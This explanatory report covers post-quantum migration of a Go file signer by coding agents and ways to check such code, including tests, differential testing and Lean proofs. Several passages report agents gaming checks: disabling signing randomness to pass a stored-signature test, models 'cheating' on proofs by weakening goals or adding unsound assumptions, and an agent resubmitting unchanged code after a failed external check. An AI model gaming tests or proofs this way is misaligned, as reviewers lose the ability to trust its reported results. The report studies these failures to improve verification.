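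In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable algorithms. It will deprecate RSA and similar algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Anyone who uses a deprecated algorithm must accept some risk. The most sensitive federal systems must switch to new signature algorithms by the end of 2031, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). NIST notes that similar migrations took 10 to 20 years, which makes it tempting to hand the work to coding agents.

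The main replacement for RSA signatures is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. Its security depends on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions) that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. ML-DSA-44 is its smallest version.

### What changes besides the function call

A team first has to find every place where it uses RSA, and a text search returns too many matches. In *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing*, Shaw (2026) combined pattern matching with a language model that judged each match, and ran the tool on five open-source libraries. The reported precision of 72% excludes matches in test code. With those included, just under half of the matches that Shaw labelled by hand (298 of 602) were real uses in production code. The reported recall of 100% means little, because Shaw checked only matches that the tool had reported. RSA calls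 that the tool missed, such as those under an unusual name, would affect neither figure.

The next step is to change the program. The table compares a signer using RSA with 2,048-bit keys and one using ML-DSA-44. The ML-DSA sizes come from NIST slides by Regenscheid (2026).

| | RSA-2048 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 256 bytes and a short exponent | 1,312 bytes |
| Signature | 256 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
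| Input to the signing function | A 32-byte digest (fingerprint) of the file | The whole file and a context |
| Signing the same file twice | Gives the same signature | Normally gives two different signatures |

A compiler will detect almost none of this. If the door lock's update message reserves 256 bytes for a signature, the new signature won't fit, and both ends of the protocol have to change. A test that compares a newly generated signature with a stored one will fail even if the new code is correct. An agent could make that test pass by turning off the randomness in signing, which takes a single parameter in OpenSSL, and nobody would notice that the program no longer signs as intended.

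An RSA signer can hash a large file in pieces and pass only the 32-byte digest to the signing function, but OpenSSL's ordinary ML-DSA functions also need the message itself, all in one call. A program that signs a four-gigabyte disk image may therefore run out of memory unless its author handles large files separately.

### A file signer and its contract

Alquwayfili (2025), in *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, tested agents on a small migration of this kind. (The figures here are from the September 2026 version.) The agent starts with a Go program that uses RSA-2048 and has three commands: `keygen` makes a key pair, `sign` signs a file and `verify` checks the signature. It has to use CIRCL, Cloudflare's cryptographic library, to write a second program that has the same commands but uses ML-DSA-44.

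The agent also receives a written contract, which overrides the old code wherever the two disagree. Its main requirements are:

- to sign the file itself, where the RSA program signed a digest;
- to use the text `filesigner/v1` as the context for signing and verifying;
- to store keys in standard formats that other software can open;
- to sign with fresh randomness each time;
- to return exit code 1 for an invalid signature and 3 for input that isn't a proper key or signature at all.

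A *signing context* is a short label that the algorithm mixes into what it signs. It stops people from reusing a signature for another purpose. If the lock company signs firmware and settings files with one key but gives them different contexts, an attacker can't pass off a signed settings file as firmware. According to the manual page OpenSSL's *EVP_SIGNATURE-ML-DSA*, the label can be up to 255 bytes long and is empty by default. The algorithm puts a zero byte, the length of the context and the context itself in front of the message. For the message "pay Alice 10" the two cases look like this, with `0d` standing for 13, the length of the label:

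```
00 | 0d | filesigner/v1 | pay Alice 10     required context
00 | 00 |               | pay Alice 10     empty context
```

These are different byte strings, so a signature on one is not valid for the other. ML-DSA allows an empty context, and no library will reject it. It is wrong here only because this application requires a different one.

A *key encoding* is the arrangement of a key in a file. The contract asks for a format called SubjectPublicKeyInfo for public keys and one called PKCS#8 for private keys. Both put a label in front of the key that identifies the algorithm. The result then goes into PEM, a text wrapper with a line such as `BEGIN PUBLIC KEY` at the top. For an ML-DSA-44 public key the label and its length fields take up just 22 bytes:

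```
PEM( label for ML-DSA-44 + 1,312 key bytes )     standard public key
PEM( 1,312 key bytes )                           unlabelled key
```

Some agents wrote the unlabelled version. Their `verify` command removed the wrapper, found the 1,312 bytes it expected and accepted the program's own signatures. OpenSSL couldn't load the key from the same file because the label was missing. A person looking at the file would see correct first and last lines with a block of unreadable characters between them.

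### Checking in both directions

A local test, like the three-line one for the signing library, has a program verify its own signature. The experiment also exchanged keys and signatures with OpenSSL. Let A be the agent's program and B be OpenSSL. S stands for signing, V for verifying (with 1 meaning "valid"), sk and pk for the private and public key, m for the message and $c^*$ for the required context. Then both of these must hold:

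$$V_B(pk_A, m, S_A(sk_A, m, c^*), c^*) = 1$$

$$V_A(pk_B, m, S_B(sk_B, m, c^*), c^*) = 1$$

In the first equation, the agent's program (A) generates the keys and signature, and OpenSSL checks them. In the second, the roles are reversed. The local test uses A on both sides, so it can pass with any context, key format or message preparation that the two halves of A share. If the agent kept the old step of hashing the file first in both `sign` and `verify`, the local test would pass but both equations would fail.

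Both directions are necessary. A program that signs with an empty context but verifies with the right one satisfies the second equation and fails the first. A `verify` command that accepts everything also satisfies the second equation, so the checker tries inputs that the program must refuse, including an altered message, the wrong key and the wrong context. It counts a crash as an error rather than a rejection.

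The checker has 40 checks, each run on new keys and a new random message. They don't test 40 separate properties, because four only confirm that the setup is working and one unreadable key file can make many later checks fail. The messages are at most 4,096 bytes long, so a program that can't handle a disk image could still pass all 40 checks.

### What happened in 160 attempts

The main experiment used models small enough for Alquwayfili to run on local graphics cards. There were four configurations, with 40 attempts each. All the agents had the contract, the compiler, the documentation and OpenSSL. In half of the attempts, the agent could also run the external checker and see which checks failed. Agents without the checker could still use the other tools to write their own interoperability tests. Each attempt ended when the agent finished, after an hour, or after 60 requests to the model,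 whichever came first.

| Configuration | Passed all 40, without checker | Passed all 40, with checker | Passed locally, failed externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8, 128K context window | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8, 32K context window | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 |

A team that relied on the local test would have accepted 52 patches, and 12 of them, almost a quarter, broke the contract. That share depends heavily on the model. None of the patches from Qwen3.8 with the larger window that passed the local test broke the contract, while all eight that passed from Qwen3-Coder did.

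Key files caused most of Qwen3-Coder's failures. It produced 30 patches that compiled, but OpenSSL couldn't load the public key from any of them. The paper's illustration of a program that both signs and verifies with an empty context doesn't match any of the recorded examples. In one recorded attempt, the agent signed with an empty context but verified with the right one, so even the local test failed. The agent then read the checker's report and corrected the signing call, but it never fixed the key files, and the final patch still failed 18 checks.

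Optional access to the checker did not raise the success rate in any configuration. The samples are small, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible, but the session records suggest why access made little difference. Qwen3.8 with the larger window ran the checker in 18 attempts, and each time the patch was already correct. With the smaller window, it never ran the checker. Nemotron ran it in two of 20 attempts. Qwen3-Coder ran it in 16 attempts and often couldn't act on the result. In one, the checker reported that OpenSSL could not read the keys. The agent read some documentation, repeated its own local test, saw it pass and submitted the same code.

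Alquwayfili tested only checks that agents could choose to run, so this result is weak evidence about the checker's value as a condition for merging. A server that ran the 40 checks on every patch and blocked any that failed would have stopped all 12 misleading patches, whether or not the agent could repair them. For critical code, a required check seems the obvious choice, since it takes about 11 seconds for a patch that compiles.

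The largest difference came from the size of the model's *context window*, a setting that a reviewer would never see. The context window (unrelated to the signing context) is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a long session it has to hold the instructions, the code, the output of every command and the model's own reasoning. When Alquwayfili cut Qwen3.8's window from about 131,000 tokens to about 33,000 and changed nothing else, full passes fell from 36 of 40 to 4 of 40. With the smaller window, 21 attempts ended because the session no longer fitted, and the other 19 because the model repeatedly gave answers that the agent software couldn't interpret.

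So a record that lists only "Qwen3.8" doesn't distinguish the configuration that usually succeeded from the one that usually failed. The evidence file suggested earlier for Maria Keller's change has the same gap, and for critical code it would be worth adding the context window and the version of the agent software. A larger window isn't enough by itself. Nemotron had the larger one, never filled it and still completed no migrations.

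### Four trials with stronger models

Alquwayfili also gave the task to two of the strongest models available in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, the company's coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code. Each made one attempt with the checker and one without, and all four programs passed all 40 checks. GPT-6 Astra took about six minutes per attempt and Claude Fable 5.1 about three.

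These four trials matter as much as the 160, because a company with critical code to migrate is more likely to use a model of this class than a model that fits on a local graphics card. They show that the task was solvable with the materials provided, and that current agents can get key formats, contexts and exit codes right without being told which check failed. Anyone who cites the 12 misleading patches as evidence that coding agents can't do this work should also cite these results. Running the checker may have helped in one trial. GPT-6 Astra's first version failed 19 checks, and by the second time it ran the checker, every check passed. But its other attempt succeeded without the checker, so it might have found the faults anyway.

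By the calculation used earlier for 20 clean deployments, four successes by a single system would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Here two systems had only two trials each, so the evidence about each is even weaker. (A further Claude attempt lost its connection after six actions, and Alquwayfili replaced it before scoring.) These models also ran in different agent software from the local ones, so the trials can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

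Both sets of results cover only one small Go program, one version of ML-DSA and one outside implementation. The checks don't include published test vectors, and they can't show that the code is constant-time. The released material contains the measurements but not the programs the agents wrote, so outsiders can't inspect the four successful ones for faults the checks missed.

The migration also depended heavily on the contract. Somebody had already chosen the algorithm, the context, the file formats and the error codes, and had specified them precisely enough for a machine to test. If a maintainer just asks an agent to "make the signer quantum-safe", the agent will make those choices itself. They will probably be sensible, but the company may not learn what they were until a customer's software rejects a file.

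### Whether one second implementation is enough

Testing against OpenSSL revealed mistakes that the agents' own tests missed. However, *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) shows that no single partner program is sufficient for testing one kind of migration. The study covers *key exchange*, in which two computers agree on a secret key at the start of a connection. Each computer lists the methods it accepts, and they use one that both have. If they share no post-quantum method, they normally still connect using an older one.

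Han examined 13 released client programs for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Together, the clients support two families of post-quantum methods, ML-KEM and NTRU Prime, but some support only one family and two support neither. Han then removed one family at a time from a server that offered both and recorded the result for each client.

| Client used for the check | After removing ML-KEM | After removing NTRU Prime |
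|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH 9.6 | Still post-quantum | Loses protection |
| Go's SSH library, AsyncSSH | Loses protection | Still post-quantum |
| OpenSSH 10.5, Dropbear | Still post-quantum | Still post-quantum |

No client in the table detects both removals, and Han argues that none could. A client detects that a family is gone only when it ends up without post-quantum protection, which can't happen if it can fall back on the other family. The newest OpenSSH client, which an engineer would probably choose for the test, detects neither removal because it supports both families. Testing with two clients, one limited to each family, detects both removals. Even that isn't always enough, because reordering a server's list can produce different results for two clients that support exactly the same methods.

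The same problem appeared on nginx, a web server. Han compared several ways of checking 16 changed configurations, six of which removed post-quantum protection for at least one client. Reading the changed file caught two of the six, and reading nginx's printout of its settings caught four. Connecting with a standard client caught all six. Connecting with a client built to look for post-quantum support missed one, in which the server still offered the new method but had moved it down its list.

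Agents do produce this last state, which the specialised client misses, in ordinary work. In a separate test, Han gave them a ticket asking for the standard client to use the older method. When the ticket said that the new method used too much processor time, 33 of 90 attempts ended in this state. When it said that older clients couldn't connect, 11 did. The ticket had asked for the loss of protection, but a team that checked only with the specialised client would not have noticed it.

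Han's proof covers only SSH, and it transfers to the file signer only in part. A signature file involves no negotiation, so OpenSSL can't hide a fault by switching to another method. Checking against one independent program worked well for the mistakes in Alquwayfili's experiment, but it shows only whether the code works with that program. Private keys are a likely source of trouble with others, because software can store an ML-DSA private key as a 32-byte seed, as the much longer key computed from it, or as both. The standard for these formats, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2025), appeared more than a year after ML-DSA itself. In a bug report, Weijun Wang notes that version 24 of Java's development kit stored the long form and that its encoding might change, since the standard wasn't final. A signer that passes every test with OpenSSL's keys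 might still fail to open a key file written by that version.

A company should therefore test with every implementation and version its partners run, in both directions. For a file signer with three known customers, this may mean two or three programs. For a public SSH server, nobody knows every client that connects, so the team has to choose a set of clients, write down why it chose them, and revise the set as clients change.

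### Decisions that remain with people

*SoK* (Shakya, Costello and Arachchilage, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of post-quantum migration in software and found that the evidence comes mostly from controlled or early-stage settings. None of the studies on implementing the new algorithms explicitly dealt with requirements, deployment or maintenance. Alquwayfili's contract also avoids these stages. It leaves the RSA program untouched and requires the new one to treat an RSA key as malformed input. That simplifies the experiment, but a company must decide how to handle its old files and partners before an agent starts.

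**Hybrid or direct replacement.** A *hybrid* signature combines an old algorithm with a new one. For example, *pqsign*, a file signer by pscheid92, signs with both Ed25519, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and ML-DSA-65, and requires both signatures to be valid, so a forger has to break both algorithms. In *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable*, Hudson, president of the OpenSSL Corporation, considers hybrids attractive for organisations that don't want to rely on the new algorithms alone. A hybrid adds a second key to protect, more code and another migration later to remove the old algorithm. It also needs a new file format. *PostQuantum.FileEncryption.Signing*, a software package with the same pair of algorithms, uses a 3,379-byte file with a header that identifies the format version and the algorithms.

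The rule for combining the two results needs particular care:

```
valid = verifyOld(file) && verifyNew(file)   // a forger must break both
valid = verifyOld(file) || verifyNew(file)   // breaking either is enough
```

A test that signs a file both ways and verifies it will pass with either line. The second line is weaker than using ML-DSA alone, but an agent asked to keep old files working has a good reason to write it. Direct replacement seems reasonable for files that the company can easily re-sign if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA. The case for a hybrid is stronger where the verifying key must last many years and is hard to replace.

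Switching to a new algorithm does not invalidate a contract the company signed with RSA in 2024. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* explains that "disallowed" in NIST's timetable means nobody may use an algorithm to apply new protection. Checking an old signature applies no new protection, so it is still allowed. But once someone can forge RSA signatures, they can also date a forgery 2024, and checking the signature won't reveal that it is fake.

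The company can sign the old files again with ML-DSA, but the new signature shows only that the company vouches for them today, and the person who signed in 2024 may have left. Alternatively, it can add a post-quantum time stamp, a signed statement that the old signature existed on a certain date. A guide by Keyfactor, which sells signing software, shows the commands for adding one to an existing signature file. It seems safest for the stamp to cover the document and the public key as well. Either method works only if the company finishes before RSA forgeries become possible. Whoever would have to defend the documents in court should choose the method, and this is rarely the engineer who prompts the agent.

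Someone has to decide which program checks which files, and how long the company will maintain the old program. If an archive script calls the new program on a file from 2024, the script gets exit code 3 and may report a good document as damaged.

Some partners will upgrade later than others because deadlines differ between countries and companies. France's cybersecurity agency will stop vetting products without quantum-safe encryption from 2027, while several governments have set 2035 as the target for their full transition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. A company that signs files can support partners that haven't upgraded by publishing two separate signature files, one RSA and one ML-DSA. Partners with old software can keep using the RSA signature and ignore the other. This protects only the partners that check the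 ML-DSA signature, so each of the others needs an agreed end date, and someone at the company has to be willing to enforce it, even against a good customer.

**Fallback.** The remaining decision is what a program should do when it cannot check a post-quantum signature. If a partner's software accepts RSA whenever the ML-DSA file is missing, an attacker who can forge RSA signatures can get a forgery accepted by leaving that file out. The software should instead use a stored list of senders that have upgraded, which the attacker does not control. It should reject anything from a sender on the list that lacks an ML-DSA signature.

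Refusing connections that would fall back to older encryption can lock out customers, and a hospital might reasonably prefer older encryption to no connection. Software that allows the fallback needs to count how often it happens and for whom, since users won't report a connection that works. OpenSSH has warned users about such fallbacks since version 10.1, but Han found that it still reports success to calling scripts and that the server doesn't record the fallback. An automated job would therefore keep running without post-quantum protection for years.

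## Checking code with tests, second implementations and proofs

OpenSSL exposed the file signers' mistakes because each mistake changed a key, a signature or an exit code. Other serious faults leave every output correct, so a test that checks only outputs will miss them, however many inputs it uses.

### Comparing a 16-byte tag

Suppose the door lock obeys a command only if it arrives with a valid *authentication tag*, 16 bytes that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The lock computes the tag again and compares the two. An agent might write the comparison like this:

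```
bool tag_ok(const uint8_t *got, const uint8_t *want) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        if (got[i] != want[i]) return false;
    return true;
}
```

The loop stops at the first wrong byte, so a tag with more correct bytes at the start takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure this sends "unlock" with a made-up tag and tries all 256 values of the first byte. The correct value takes longest, because the lock goes on to look at the second byte. The attacker keeps that value and starts on the second byte. The whole tag takes at most

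$$16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$$

guesses. If the timing revealed nothing, the attacker would have to guess all 16 bytes together, which could take up to $256^{16} = 2^{128}$ guesses, a number with 39 digits.

A real attack is harder than this. One extra comparison takes about a millionth of a second or less, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out other delays. With 1,000 repetitions, the attack needs up to four million messages, and if the lock waits a second after each wrong tag, that takes 47 days. The lock must also accept repeated attempts at the same message, or the correct tag will keep changing. A limit on failed attempts therefore helps a lot, but the usual remedy is to replace the body of the function:

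```
    uint8_t diff = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        diff |= got[i] ^ want[i];
    return diff == 0;
```

Here `^` gives zero when two bytes are equal, and `|=` collects any differences in `diff`. The code is constant-time because it reads all 16 bytes whatever they contain. The two versions return the same answer for every possible pair of tags, so most checks can't distinguish them.

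| Check | Result for the loop that stops early |
|---|---|
| Tests and published test vectors | Pass, because every answer is right |
| Fuzzing (running the code on huge numbers of generated inputs) | Passes, because nothing crashes |
| Differential testing against the constant-time version | Passes, because the two never disagree |
| Proof that the function returns true exactly when the tags match | Succeeds, because the statement is true |
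| Static analysis that tracks secrets | Reports the leak, if somebody marked the correct tag as secret |
| Timing measurements on the lock | Reveal the leak, if they are precise enough |

### How a compiler can bring the leak back

A compiler has to preserve a program's results, but not its running time. In the constant-time version, nothing in the loop can clear a bit of `diff` once it is set, so the answer is then certain to be "false". The compiler is allowed to generate code that leaves the loop at that point, which puts the leak back into the program that customers receive. This can happen after a change of compiler version or optimisation setting, even if the source code stays the same.

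Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, acknowledges this problem for libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from Cryspen. Cryspen relies on careful coding practices to reduce the risk but gives no formal guarantee about timing in the compiled program.

Static analysis examines code without running it. OpenSSL Conference's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, slides about libcrux, describes an analysis that forbids code from comparing secret integers, branching on them, using them as array indices, or doing arithmetic on them, such as division, whose running time depends on their values. The last rule matters because of KyberSlash, a flaw in several implementations of Kyber, the forerunner of the key-exchange standard ML-KEM, in which the time taken by a division depended on a secret. The libcrux team found the flaw while verifying its own code. According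 to the slides, the analysis covers only the source code and does not prevent leaks that the compiler or processor introduces.

Somebody therefore has to check the compiled program. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that Microsoft does this for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. The company combines fuzzing designed to find leaks with symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths with unknowns in place of actual values. They call this protection informal. It covers known leaks on x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs, so it is little help for a lock that uses a different kind of chip.

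An engineer can test the lock by sending it tags with a right or wrong first byte, in random order, and comparing the response times over perhaps a million attempts. A clear difference shows a leak. If there is no difference, any leak is probably smaller than the noise, though an attacker with better equipment might still detect it. The engineer has to repeat the test whenever the compiler, its settings or the chip changes.

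### Who wrote the tests

When a fault does change an output, whether a test catches it depends largely on where the test's expected answer comes from. An agent that writes tests after reading its own code can easily carry the code's mistakes into them. Huang and colleagues (2026), cited in Ferris and Bonilla's *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), found that showing a model incorrect code can make the tests it writes substantially less accurate and less able to find bugs.

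An easy way to check the tests is to break the code on purpose and run them again, which programmers call *mutation testing*. For example, changing `i < 16` to `i < 1` in the tag comparison makes the lock accept about one random tag in 256, but the tests will still pass if every wrong tag in them differs from the correct one in its first byte. Mutation testing works whoever wrote the tests, but it can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. It helps to have a different model write the tests from only the standard and the function's name and arguments, though two models can misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

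Published test vectors are more independent, because someone outside the project worked out the expected answers. Bhargavan says that Cryspen's automated tests include vectors from Wycheproof, a public collection. But tests that use vectors check only the calls they make, and a fault in SymCrypt shows how much they can miss.

SymCrypt's developers ported SHAKE, a function that turns a message into as much random-looking output as the caller wants, from C to Rust, and the Rust code had a bug. Suppose a program takes 3 bytes of output and then asks for 16 more. The code correctly wrote the 5 bytes left over from the current 8-byte block, but then wrote the next whole block at the start of the output instead of after those 5 bytes. This overwrote the 5 bytes and left five later positions with whatever the memory had held before. A test vector that takes all of its output in one call passes,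 because that call starts at the beginning of a block. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use the interface that delivers output over several calls.

### Second implementations

SymCrypt's developers found the SHAKE fault by differential testing. For a function like this, an engineer could give two implementations the same thousands of random sequences of requests, such as 3 bytes, then 16, then 1. If the outputs differ, somebody has to check the standard to find out which is wrong. The outputs will match if both implementations contain the same mistake, which is a particular risk when one agent wrote both or translated one from the other.

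*Chai* (2026) describes an AI system that applied this method to libraries that check website certificates and login tokens. The system found over 100 vulnerabilities and security bugs. One let attackers get around the certificate checks in wolfSSL, a library that ships in billions of devices. In each of the library faults, the library accepted something it should have rejected. Ordinary use doesn't reveal such a fault, because genuine certificates still work.

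Chai's developers also asked two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to examine the same libraries. In each of the three formats tested, both agents missed the large majority of the differences Chai had found. Chai's developers designed this comparison themselves, but the result is plausible, because two programs that disagree on a particular certificate give an investigator a definite place to start.

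Fuzzing needs no second implementation if the tester is looking only for crashes and memory errors, but it may never generate the input that triggers a bug. *Bounded model checking* considers every input up to a set size. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports that this method found three bugs in a production system's libraries that fuzzing and memory-error detectors had missed. In one of them, a number wrapped around to a small value. The system's developers were reporting on their own tool, so this is weak evidence of how often bounded model checking finds bugs that the other methods miss.

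### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input of every size. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a large project that has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. The project mainly provided a guarantee that certain errors cannot occur in the functions it verified. Writing down exactly what each function requires also exposed missing safety warnings and incorrect documentation.

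Proofs used to take specialists months or years. SymCrypt is the best-documented case of handing most of that labour to AI. The process that Ho and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. People and agents copy the cryptographic standard, line by line where possible, into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This copy is the *specification*.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates the library's Rust code into Lean.
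3. Agents write a proof that the translated code always does what the specification demands.
4. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that checks each step of a proof, accepts or rejects it.

The kernel checks the agents' proofs, so nobody has to trust or even read them. The proofs are about 125,000 lines long and cover 16,680 lines of Rust. The core specification has 2,827 lines. Several of the verified algorithms, including ML-DSA, are experimental versions that Microsoft doesn't distribute. Ho and colleagues estimate that a proof costs a few dollars per line of Rust. An agent now needs about a week to specify, write and verify another algorithm, and people need a few days to review the result.

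Another system proved the correctness of curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $466.99, according to *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026). That price does not include writing the descriptions of what the library's public functions should do, or the trusted mathematical facts the system started from.

The SymCrypt project found a fault close to the tag example in a Rust implementation of FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A constant-time function compared two lists of 16-bit numbers and collected their differences in `diff`. Its last line should turn a zero into 255, meaning "equal", and anything else into 0:

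```
((diff as u32).wrapping_sub(1) >> 8) as u8    // should be >> 16
```

The function correctly returns 255 if `diff` is 0 and 0 if `diff` is 1. But if the lists differ in every bit position, `diff` is 65,535 and the function returns 255, wrongly reporting that they are equal. A test that flips one low bit would miss the bug, and so would many reviewers' quick checks by hand. Ho and colleagues call the bug dangerous because the program could return a value that depends on a secret it should have protected. They do not say whether a person or a model wrote the line, so the case doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

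A proof depends on several parts, and the kernel checks only one of them.

| Part | What could be wrong | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It differs from the standard | A person, helped by test vectors |
| Theorem (the statement proved) | It promises less than users need | A person |
| Proof | A step does not follow | The kernel |
| Translator and compiler | The Lean model or the machine code differs in meaning from the source | Mostly nobody; tests of the compiled program help |
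| Hardware | An instruction differs from its manual, or its timing depends on a secret | Tests on the actual chip |

A person has to read the theorem with particular care, because Ho and colleagues found that models still try to "cheat" by weakening the goal or adding unsound assumptions. While the proofs are under way, agents need human approval to edit the specification, the assumptions or the code.

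Even a theorem with a valid proof can guarantee less than it appears to. Lean (2026), the project that develops the language, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. The theorem doesn't establish that other programs can open the compressed files, just as a signer that accepts its own signatures may still not work with OpenSSL. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which is better evidence of compatibility.

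### Where verified software has failed

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the AI-written zlib. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and had it run fuzzers for about 19 hours. Over 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code.

They did reveal two faults outside it. The part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had verified, crashed on a 156-byte file that claimed to contain an enormous amount of data. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To read $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $n + 24$ bytes of memory. If a file claimed the largest possible 64-bit size, the sum wrapped around:

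$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but could read far more than that into them. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime is correct.

A proof checker can also accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. When a program tried to read one byte at an impossibly distant position in a text, the logical definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Anyone could combine the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The false proof relied on `native_decide`, an option that accepts the compiled code's answer, and not on a fault in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers have fixed the mismatch. Ho and colleagues list the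 same option among the things they trust. The command `#print axioms` shows whether a proof depends on `native_decide`, and independently written kernels can recheck the proof.

The sharpest dispute about verified cryptography concerns libcrux. On 12 February 2026 Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. On the same day Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) described three defects in its specifications and proofs. One was in the specification of a step of ML-KEM that expands a compressed $d$-bit number $x$:

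$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 1664}{2^d} \right\rfloor \quad\text{where the standard requires}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

For $d = 10$ and $x = 1$, the specification gives 4 and the standard gives 3. (Symbolic Software says that the two disagree on every input, which is slightly too strong, because both give 0 for $d = 11$ and $x = 0$.) The Rust code was right and the specification was wrong, so an attempt to prove that the code met the specification should have failed. But the build settings made the proof checker accept that module without checking it. The checker had also accepted, without checking, a statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, in a file that the project's documentation listed as fully verified.

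Bhargavan says that every change must pass verification again before it is merged. Symbolic Software replies that the default settings skip slow modules and that no automated run turns them back on. Symbolic Software sells security services and was already in a bitter argument with Cryspen, but anyone can check the settings and arithmetic it quotes. None of the three defects would have given a user a wrong answer, but they damaged the claim that somebody had checked the code.

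*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the program reused numbers that must never repeat. Bhargavan, who also worked on the older verified library HACL\*, describes a similar pattern there. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the small pieces of unverified code that connect the library to different platforms. A second paper by Kobeissi, *Verification Facade* (2026), claims that the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for verification can change the code's meaning.

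### FORGE: proofs for generated control software

Cryptographic standards specify exactly what the output should be, but control software for a robot or vehicle usually starts from requirements in ordinary language. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called FORGE to verify code written from such requirements.

In one pipeline, Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in a restricted form of Java. The pipeline then extracts a model of the controller's modes and the events that move it between them. Three verification tools examine the result. Dafny checks that each transition meets its stated conditions, FDR4 looks for situations where the controller gets stuck, and Isabelle proves that every mode has a permitted next step and that certain facts always hold. The pipeline turns each failure into an instruction for Claude's next attempt. The developers tried the pipeline on a small ground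 robot, a robot that searches for chemical leaks and the collision-avoidance controller of an underwater vehicle.

All 15 full runs passed every tool within two or three rounds. In a separate experiment, none of 30 programs passed on the first attempt, although 19 compiled. In a third experiment, Claude was given the errors from compiling and extraction but not the verification results, and all 15 final programs failed at least one tool. This is good evidence that the verification tools provided useful feedback that a compiler could not.

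The experiment partly measured whether the code suited the pipeline, so the result of zero out of 30 doesn't mean that Claude wrote 30 dangerous controllers. All ten programs for the ground robot contained a name, `clock`, that clashed with a reserved word. All ten for the chemical detector failed to compile. In another run, Isabelle flagged a final mode with no way out, which was harmless in the Java.

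The larger limitation is that the pipeline derives much of what it proves from the Java itself. If Claude gave the underwater vehicle too short a stopping distance, the extracted model could contain the same distance, and the tools might find nothing wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements check catches a missing requirement but not one that the code implements incorrectly. They count it as an advantage that the developer never has to read the formal models, but for critical code somebody should at least read the statements that the tools prove. An early version of the pipeline gave Dafny and Isabelle statements to prove that were simply "true". Such proofs always succeed, so its developers added an audit for empty statements. Nobody has yet shown that the extraction preserves the program's meaning or qualified the tools for certification. All the tests used one AI model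 and similar controllers.

### When checks and reviewing agents mislead

Most organisations have no proofs and rely on automated tests, monitors and AI reviewers. Ferris and Bonilla studied what happened to such checks over six months at a healthcare practice. The operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, used Claude to build a working platform for scheduling, payroll and notes. One Claude agent wrote the code for a change and another reviewed it in a fresh session. The operator then tried the change on a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to real patient data.

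This worked well for anything she could see on the screen, but less well for backups and audits. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if 20 of 100 checks never ran and the other 80 passed, it would show 100%. The most harmful monitor treated long-running work as a failure and repeatedly "repaired" it, which disrupted the business.

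The operator sensibly recreated past failures to see whether the tests would catch them, as in mutation testing. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with four outside lists of security concerns and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. An item counted as covered if a relevant check existed, which doesn't show that the platform was secure. The study has one operator, one platform and no comparison group, and the operator helped design the process she was describing. But the failures are specific, came from project records as well as interviews, and could all occur in a company with many engineers. For example, a door-lock maker's dashboard could easily stay green because the test rig for one model of lock has been switched off.

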